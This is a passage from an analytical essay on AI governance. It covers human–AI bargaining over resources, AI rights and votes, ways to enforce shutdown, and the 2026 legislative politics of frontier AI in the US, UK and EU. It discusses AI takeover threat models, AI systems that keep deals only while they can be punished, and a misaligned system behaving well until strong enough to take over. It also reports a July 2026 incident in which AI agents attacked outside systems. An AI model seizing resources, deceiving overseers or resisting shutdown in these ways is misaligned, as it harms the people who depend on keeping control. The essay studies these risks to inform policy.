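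*qV* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

| Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side stays peaceful |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 4% |

When trade is only slightly better than attacking, it requires almost perfect trust. Salib and Goldstein think that passing a law on AI rights would itself build trust by signaling that people intend to trade.

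They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the idea plausible, but they come from conflicts between humans, where neither side could copy itself overnight or expect to do without the other in a few years, as AI systems might.

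### When trade stops paying

An AI that does everything better than people might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. For the same reason, an AI that seeks prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers while it searched.

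Paying people to work for it makes sense for an AI only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. An AI that needs more chips can pay its workers in energy and vaccine formulas. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it just by staying alive, and its best plan may be to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark". Nobody knows which resource an AI will be short of.

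The balance of power affects the terms of any deal. In one example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%. Each side can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 40%. The other rows of the table show the same calculation for stronger AI systems.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Share humans could get in a deal |
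|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 to 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 4 to 24% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 to 1.1% |

A deal is possible in every row of the table. Salib and Goldstein conclude that only an extremely powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. That may be right, but people would feel much as if they had lost a war if the peace left them with 1% of everything.

### Would powerful AI disempower people?

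The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, warns against assuming that people must lose whatever power AI gains. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over someone. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can her patients. The instrumental convergence thesis, the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, concerns the power to do things, so it doesn't show without further argument that people would end up with less power.

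He describes three harms that AI systems could cause. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate control over what people do. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they lack food. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. People could suffer one without the others. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth and live well, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything that happens there. Disenfranchisement would be the hardest for voters to notice, because elections could carry on as usual while having less and less effect.

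The worst outcomes depend on the AI's goals. A system that only has to give good advice on a share purchase within the next minute has no use for a galaxy's worth of resources, but one that seeks prime numbers can always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether training will produce such unlimited goals.

He also thinks AI systems would want power over people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. Salib and Goldstein expect contracts to keep the peace in roughly the same range. Similar conditions could therefore lead to trade or to forced labour, depending on which suits the AI better. If an AI used force, people would retaliate and might find allies among other AI systems. But Bales cites research suggesting that although trade between two countries makes war between them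 less likely, having many trading partners can make war more likely, because each partner matters less. AI systems that could trade with one another might have less reason to keep the peace with us.

Bales doubts that AI will take over but calls the question unsettled. Even an AI that doesn't take over will leave people poorer if it takes scarce land and minerals before they can.

### Dividing power among AI systems

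Constitutions divide power so that people don't have to rely on a good ruler. Cappelen and colleagues use a toy model to ask whether it would help to have many superintelligent AI systems instead of one. Let *p* be the chance that such a system is aligned. With a single system, humanity has a chance *p* of getting everything and otherwise dies out. With many systems, a fraction *p* will be aligned. If all the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones should secure about a fraction *p* of the resources, and humanity survives with that share.

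If *p* is 70%, the choice is between a 70% chance of everything and a guaranteed 70% share. The two are equal on average, but anyone who dislikes gambling with survival should prefer the guaranteed share.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why this may fail. The systems may fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned systems may be able to destroy humanity easily even while aligned ones exist. Making a system safe may make it less capable, which would weaken the aligned side in negotiations. If each aligned system had half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, the human share would fall from 70% to about 54%.

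Fighting between the systems would matter more than humanity getting a smaller share. Suppose the bargain has a 60% chance of lasting, and nobody survives if it breaks down. When *p* is 20%, having many systems raises humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 60%. When *p* is 70%, it lowers that chance from 70% to 60%. Dividing power is therefore most attractive when people are bad at alignment. But the model assumes that some systems turn out well while others don't. If every company makes the same mistake in training, all the systems could be misaligned. The agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026 also showed that AI agents can cooperate against outsiders.

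One proposal for liberal democracies focuses more on the risk from the people who control AI. An AI that always did what its operator wanted would give that operator enormous power, and sooner or later someone would abuse it. Under the proposal, democracies would develop advanced AI over generations as a shared institution, comparable to a university or a constitutional court, and independent enough to refuse a president who wants to become a dictator. People would broadly satisfy the AI's own preferences, and it would help them in return. Supporters call this symbiosis.

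The comparison with a court also shows the weakness of the idea. Judges can strike down an order, but they depend on others to carry out their rulings, and they eventually retire. An AI strong enough to stop a dictator could probably also stop a parliament that wanted to correct it. It would be safer to let the AI refuse orders without giving it the means to impose its own.

### Property, protected party or citizen

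Most of these arrangements require the law to treat an AI system as something more than property, and some lawmakers have already ruled that out. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union never created one. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning sentient AI. Someone could consistently support both, wanting nobody to build such a system but wanting people to treat it decently if it exists.

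The case against giving AI systems any standing is mostly about safety. An AI with a bank account can hire people and buy computers or weapons, and an AI with rights may be harder to switch off. A company might also try to escape liability by blaming its legally independent product. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites a Guardian article in which an AI pioneer says humans should be ready to shut AI systems down.

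Salib and Goldstein reply that rights usually make no difference to safety, because people can control a weak AI and an extremely strong one could overpower them with or without rights. For AIs of intermediate strength, they expect rights to reduce the danger more often than they increase it. But a weak system could use its earnings to become a strong one. They answer that any system close to being dangerous was never really weak, which makes their claim hard to test. They also class today's systems as easy to control, which looks less certain since the July attack.

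A middle position protects AI systems but gives them no vote. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), legal personhood would not entitle an AI to "roam free", since courts already limit people's rights when they conflict, as hate-speech laws limit free speech. The paper adds that a temporary shutdown might do an AI no lasting harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that due process and a balancing of rights can reconcile AI rights with safety. For example, a citizens' assembly that set emergency limits could also require a judge's approval before anyone deleted a system. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because each could let them grow stronger without people noticing in time.

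*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers it needs. It expects AI systems to keep to this settlement partly because the settlement would protect them from each other. But if nobody may ever take an AI's computers away, a court can't seize them to pay a fine, and switching the system off might be illegal, so the AI has less to lose by breaking the law.

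### Interests nobody can measure

AI systems might also deserve protection for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether this would require consciousness, the ability to feel pain or only goals that can go unmet, and no accepted test shows whether a computer is conscious or can feel pain. Denying protection to a billion copies of a system that can suffer would be a moral disaster, but protecting them if they feel nothing could lead to human deaths by delaying medical research.

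Salib and Goldstein avoid the problem by basing rights on how AI systems behave. That is practical, but their safety argument is no reason to protect a weak AI that suffers and can't threaten anyone. If there is a 1% chance that a billion copies of an AI can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is ten million. Like the longtermists' trillion future people, such a figure could justify almost anything, so it is a poor basis for a large sacrifice. It is a better reason for cheap precautions, such as storing a retired system instead of deleting it.

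Safety is another reason to treat AI systems decently. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI would be more likely to seek power in catastrophic ways if people constantly replaced systems like it, took what those systems produced and frustrated their goals.

### Votes for something that can copy itself

The argument for giving AI systems full political membership starts from the principle, usually accepted by supporters of democracy, that the people a law binds should have a say in it. If AI systems had interests of their own and had to obey the law, excluding them might one day look like the exclusion of women and the poor. Without votes, their other rights might also be insecure, because a future parliament could tax away everything they earned.

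Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants keep their property without full political rights, because governments benefit from trading with them. The comparison is imperfect, since most immigrants are citizens of another country that may speak up for them, and an AI would have nobody to do this. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote.

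Copying is a much bigger obstacle. In a country with 200 million voters, an AI with one vote per copy could win a majority by making slightly more than 200 million copies of itself. Deleting them after the election would then mean killing voters. Giving one vote to each model instead would encourage companies to release hundreds of nearly identical models. Giving AI systems a fixed share of the vote would remove that incentive, but even with 10% of all votes, they could overturn any human majority smaller than about 56 to 44 if they voted together. Their makers would also have shaped their opinions in training, so a company could in effect create voters with the opinions it wanted.

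The same problem affects contracts, because if one copy of an AI system signs an agreement and another breaks it, a court needs to know whom to hold responsible. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies which share goals and coordinate are best seen as one decision-maker. If so, a million copies should probably share one set of debts and, at most, one vote. A cautious legislature could let a human advocate speak for the possible interests of AI systems without giving anyone extra votes.

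Bales points out that if AI systems with moral status already outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have more influence, but it doesn't follow that people should create them. Today's voters can still decide whether to do so, and they may find that much easier than refusing to count the votes of a billion new AI citizens later.

### When the AI can ignore the law

A democratic procedure settles whose decision counts, but it needs other means to make the losers comply. With human losers, it can rely on police, courts and the losers' hope of winning next time, but these might all fail with an AI system. An assembly could vote 100 to 0 to switch off a system that seeks only prime numbers. The vote's legitimacy might not influence the system, and the vote would work only if a technician could still cut the power and no copies were running abroad.

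Rights and bargains have the same limit, because an AI may honour its contracts only while people can punish it for breaking them. A long record of honest trade would not rule this out, any more than an AI adviser's good record does.

The legislature therefore has to secure its means of enforcement while AI systems are still too weak to resist. It could grant the training permit only if every running copy is registered and humans control the power supply and chip factories. If it let AI systems own property, it could require them to keep that property where a court could seize it. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the law could stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if the AI used its wealth to become more dangerous to people. Officials should test the off-switch regularly on systems in real use, because an untested switch may not work.

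The first signs of trouble would probably be small. The company might not be able to say how many copies are running, or officials might keep postponing the shutdown test because too many hospitals rely on the system. A regulator might also stop issuing orders that it suspects the AI would disobey, which would make the AI's compliance record look perfect.

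## Turning a decision into law and keeping it open to revision

A citizens' assembly can vote to ban every training run with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but companies don't have to obey it. Someone first has to get the assembly's recommendation onto a legislature's agenda. The legislature then has to pass a statute, and a regulator has to apply it and punish companies that break it. After a few years, the legislature should check whether the rule still fits the technology. A decision that most people support can fail at any of these steps.

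### Where decisions get stuck

In Britain, the difficulty has been getting a bill onto the government's agenda. The governing Labour Party had promised voters a law on the most advanced AI. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that "competing priorities" had delayed it and that the government still hadn't introduced a bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own in September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary member make a short case for a new law. This is an easy way to get attention, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because parliament has so little time for them.

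In the United States, the hard step is passing a statute. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill usually needs 60 votes to proceed in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

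A statute also needs a competent regulator. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The two main AI campaign groups together spent more than ten times the American centre's budget on the midterm elections. A centre that small would struggle to check every frontier model, even if the law required it to.

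Finally, a rule may not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety needed no vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. In June 2026, Trump signed his own order on frontier AI. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained, according to Newsday, that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled".

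### Voluntary promises

The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public had little part in that negotiation. In September, a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress can hardly write such a review into law without seeing how it works.

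On 29 September, Trump and six companies announced an accord on "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

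The accord became more specific on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

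One advantage of the accord is its speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, when most legislatures would still be holding hearings. The promised controls are also meant to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways, which was the problem in July. But each company hires its own auditor, and its own board judges the result. Nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline, and it can leave the accord by announcing that it has left.

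### Disclosure, audits and fines

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Other California laws that took effect at the same time deal with more immediate harms, such as those from companion chatbots.

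Under SB 53, each company still writes the framework it has to follow. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking its own rules but not for choosing weak ones. SB 53 also left out audits, so the state depends heavily on what companies and their employees report. Illinois has since passed an audit law. Auditors can catch a company that doesn't do what it says, but they can't decide how much risk is acceptable unless the law gives them a standard.

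The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives a regulator much more power. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

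Whether a fine deters a company depends on its size and on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company with a turnover of 40 billion would gain 100 million by skipping a safety test, and has a 20% chance of being caught. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation is $200,000, far less than the gain. The European maximum would be €1.2 billion, so the expected fine would be €240 million, more than the gain. If the chance of being caught fell to 5%, the expected European fine would be €60 million, which is also less than the gain.

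Nobody could collect a fine after an accident that killed everyone, so a law against catastrophic risk has to take effect before the harm occurs. This is the argument for licensing, which would require a company to get permission before a large training run, as with the training permit. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires this. A licence lets a regulator refuse permission without having to prove in court that something has gone wrong, but it also gives that regulator power over a whole industry and may protect established companies from new rivals.

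### The call for a ban

Sobel's bill, backed by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI's draft text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems and create powers to monitor AI development. On 11 September, more than 70 members of both houses of parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

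The UK government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was considering narrower measures against risks to national security. The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, was set for 13 November, but the bill had little chance of becoming law without the government's support. Sobel presents it as a way to make the government face the threat.

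A ban also has to define what it prohibits. A separate amendment that Sobel proposed, with support from more than ten MPs, would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That definition might be adequate for an emergency power, because by then officials could see what the system was doing. It is much less useful for stopping development, since nobody may know that a system fits the definition until it has escaped. A workable ban would probably need a measurable limit, such as the amount of computing used in training, but would then face Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger.

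The American equivalent, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, is still only a proposal. It would also create a cabinet-level AI agency. Common Dreams reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants action before 2027, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, thinks Congress has "maybe a year".

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How it can be undone | Position in December 2026 |
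|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The companies that signed it | A company leaves or stops complying | White House accord, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| Disclosure and audit duties | A state's attorney general or a regulator | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides the state's | In force in California; Illinois has passed an audit law |
| Duties with power to withdraw a model | The European Commission | An amendment that the European Parliament and member states accept | Enforceable in the EU |
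| Licence to train | A regulator, before training starts | The licence lapses, or the legislature ends the scheme | Not required by California or the EU |
| Ban on superintelligence | Regulators and courts at home, but abroad only through a treaty | Repeal | Bills in Britain and the United States |

The policy instruments that are easiest to adopt are also the easiest to abandon. This can be useful when a government wants to try a rule for a year before making it permanent. But companies plan their training runs years ahead and have little reason to change those plans for a promise they expect everyone to drop.

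### What AI did in the November elections

AI mattered in the American midterms, though probably less than some headlines suggested. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. A voter can call several issues major, so these answers don't show that data centres decided the vote. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

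Where data centres themselves were on the ballot, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local contests by one tally, although The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* warns that counts differ. Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about extinction. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). A town that refuses a data centre because of its water supply has not taken a position on what companies may train in the next town.

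Two networks of campaign groups spent heavily. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

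| Group | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but many of them had safe seats and would have won anyway. The clearest contest between the groups was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him. After the primaries, both groups mostly stayed out of close races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

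Campaign spending did not guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Elon Musk spent about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that they lost nearly all the statewide races.

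Both groups depend on money from the AI industry, so even the campaign for strict rules relies on a company that would have to follow them. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that it can afford to follow more easily than a smaller rival can. Wiener, whom Public First helped elect to the House, will have to show that he can support rules Anthropic dislikes.

### Why popular laws don't pass

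Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but Congress has passed no law to slow it. One reason is that voters can support a slowdown without doing anything about it, while a company can save a fortune by blocking a bill. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company has reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend a weekend campaigning for a rule worth $50 to them. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in the 1960s, and it applies well to AI, where a few companies have most of the money at stake.

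Opponents also need to block a bill at only one stage. A bill with a 70% chance of passing the House, a 70% chance of then passing the Senate, and a 70% chance of being signed by the president has only a 34% chance of becoming law. NDTV Profit makes the same point and adds that a lobby that can't stop a bill may still weaken it. Legislators also have their own interests. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

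Competition between American states adds to the difficulty, because a state that passes a strict law may lose investment to its neighbour. Companies also complain about having to follow 50 different laws. In 2025, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trade group behind that count claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

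The industry has tried to get the federal government to override these laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A lawsuit can change a law even if nobody wins it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

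The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. An early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The version that reached the House in July covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Her Republican co-author had not agreed.

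A floor is better suited to a risk that changes quickly, because one state can fix a mistake without waiting for Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year override on these grounds at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The industry's speaker fairly replied that some state laws conflict, requiring companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. Congress could settle such conflicts one by one without stopping states from requiring an audit.

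Countries compete too, and a government that fears a foreign rival may refuse to slow down even if its citizens want it to. But the argument that a country must beat its rivals may be losing its appeal. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and her colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate with voters where the party most needed it to.

### Waiting for a disaster

Some people think only a shock will overcome these obstacles, and Burnham's change of mind gives that view some support. After a cyberattack disabled parts of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, he told MPs that AI tools had enabled it and that the world was at a "tipping point". *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (The Week, 2026) quotes a commentator who thought it had taken the attack, and a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, to get him "truly exercised". *Andy Burnham Calls for Global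 AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack.

Burnham promised to chair a new cabinet committee and to seek an international "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four principles, which include human control and independent checks on developers. The attack moved AI up the agenda, but it led to principles rather than a law, and the summit that would agree the compact is in November 2027. Similarly, the July attack by OpenAI's agents was followed by an accord that nobody can enforce.

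A shock can also change which officials are in charge. A commentary in The Jakarta Post argues that AI safety is moving from technology policy into national security, where governments more readily accept economic costs. The move would help a ban pass, but security agencies tend to work in secret, so the public might find it harder to contest or repeal their decisions.

Cappelen and colleagues hope that accidents will win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, also want a ban but, like Vredenburgh, doubt that we can rely on accidents to win that support. They add that companies can call a small accident a glitch and fix it, and that a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so there might be no warning.

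Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment to build support for a freeze on frontier AI research. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions in many countries might demand a freeze to save jobs, and some employers facing ruin might join them. The freeze would protect humanity from extinction as a side effect. The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When they disappear slowly, people find new ones, governments make small concessions, and those who lose out may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI might, for a while, have reason to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

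They discuss the objections that mass unemployment could leave more skilled and angry people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power or raise the risk of war. They answer that slowing automation in advance is hard, because workers don't mobilise before they feel threatened. They also think a ban on using AI at work would leave investors free to fund research, so that much more powerful systems would arrive all at once when the ban ended.

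Another objection is that AI may become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors want profits, so companies must keep selling products that replace workers in the meantime. That is plausible but far from certain. Investors can fund losses for years if they expect a large enough return, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without any mass unemployment beforehand.

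They admit that their plan is ethically dubious, but consider it better than using accidents, since businesses are normally allowed to replace workers with machines. Yet they say this is acceptable largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. Their plan would speed up job losses in order to ban the technology that was supposed to bring those benefits, so the workers who lost their jobs would get few of them.

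The plan also has a legitimacy problem. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that people who had encouraged automation could hardly lead a workers' revolt against it, so one group would have to speed up automation while another built the coalition. They leave open whether this could work without becoming public. If a cashier discovered that campaigners had helped put her out of work to win her support for their ban, she would have good reason to reject the ban, even if it was wise.

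A coalition can form before there is mass unemployment. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the support of teachers' and actors' unions, religious groups and organisations that worry about extinction. The midterms suggest that Sterri and Skjelbred are at least right that household bills and jobs move more voters than superintelligence does. But those voters mostly got limits on buildings, and someone still has to persuade them that a research freeze would also serve their interests.

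### When strikes, votes and courts stop working

Rapid automation could also weaken the workers whom Sterri and Skjelbred rely on. A strike works because the employer loses something. When people do all the work in a port, a strike stops everything, but if AI systems do 90% of the work and can carry on alone, a strike by all the remaining workers stops only about 10% of it. The workers would be losing their bargaining power at the time they were angriest.

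Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI ever rebels. Each step may look sensible. A ministry automates its offices to save money, and a government that gets most of its taxes from five AI companies listens to them more than to voters. Those companies can then shape the next law, which makes further automation easier. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but here people may lose their influence without a final shock.

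Critics can point out that people have sources of power besides their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. A few essential workers can also have great leverage, so the last engineers able to repair a power grid might win any strike they called. And people could use AI to organise, read government contracts and spot corruption. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But pensioners' votes count because other people run the elections and enforce the results, so their example is less reassuring if machines do that work too.

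Power could also pass to a few people much faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that anyone who wants to seize power normally needs many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI systems that obeyed one leader would remove that check. A company might also build hidden loyalties into systems it sells to the government. The loser of an election could then ignore the result.

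Spreading powerful AI widely might keep any one group from seizing power, because its rivals would have AI too. But restricting access might reduce the danger from misaligned AI, so a law against one danger can increase the other. For example, a licensing scheme that leaves two companies and the army with all the most capable systems may prevent reckless training but make a coup easier. A legislature could reduce this conflict by forbidding licence holders to keep secret instructions in their models, and by giving courts and opposition parties access to systems as good as the government's.

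Courts are slow compared with AI development. If a lawsuit takes two years and a company replaces its model every four months, the judge will rule on a model six versions out of date. Judges could order a pause while they hear the case if the law lets them, but the pause would work only if the company still obeys the courts.

For now, elections in the United States clearly work. Voters defeated candidates with enormous funding and chose people who promise to regulate the AI industry. That is a reason to pass the laws soon, while public hostility can still put pressure on rich companies.

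### Keeping a law open to revision

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a law, but it can also end a law that would have survived an attempt at repeal. If a bill has a 34% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, an attempt to repeal a permanent safety law fails 66% of the time. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters must pass a new bill to keep it, so it lapses 66% of the time. Automatic expiry dates are therefore safer on permits to train than on safety duties. For a ban, the legislature could set a date by which it must hold a recorded vote, with the ban staying in force until the vote is held. Opponents would get a fair chance to end the ban, but nobody could end it by keeping the vote off the agenda.

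Besides setting fixed review dates, the law should name events that start a review within, say, 30 days, because AI can change too much between those dates. An ability that doubles every six months would be 64 times as great after three years. Such events could include finding an unexplained copy of a system outside the company, or a training run that uses ten times as much computing as any before it. A third of the legislature should also be able to start a review, so that a government can't block one to avoid bad news.

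Independent evaluators should answer to the regulator. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for them, and the regulator could assign them to companies and replace them every few years. Unlike the auditors under the White House accord, they would not lose a customer by writing a harsh report. They should publish as much as they can without helping attackers, and a court should settle disputes about what to withhold.

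Opponents of a decision need protection as well as the right to complain. Employees should be able to report a danger without losing their jobs or shares, and critics need access to the evidence. The government must not use AI to watch unions, journalists or rival parties. Under a ban, companies and patients who want it lifted should have the same protection, since they may turn out to be right.

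All these safeguards can survive on paper long after they have stopped working.

| Safeguard | Signs that it has become empty |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | The legislature renews every permit in a single vote without hearing evidence |
| Independent evaluator | No report has ever delayed a release, or evaluators regularly leave for jobs at the companies they tested |
| Review trigger | Officials change the definition of an incident after one has happened |
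| Protected opposition | Critics may speak, but they can't see test results and no longer find employers willing to hire them |
| Fines | Companies include them in the budget as an ordinary cost |

None of these signs is proof. An evaluator that has delayed no releases may have tested only safe systems, so the regulator should sometimes give evaluators a model with a known fault and see whether they find it. The White House accord will provide an early test. If all six companies have hired auditors by 31 December but don't publish the reports, the public will know little more than that the auditors exist.
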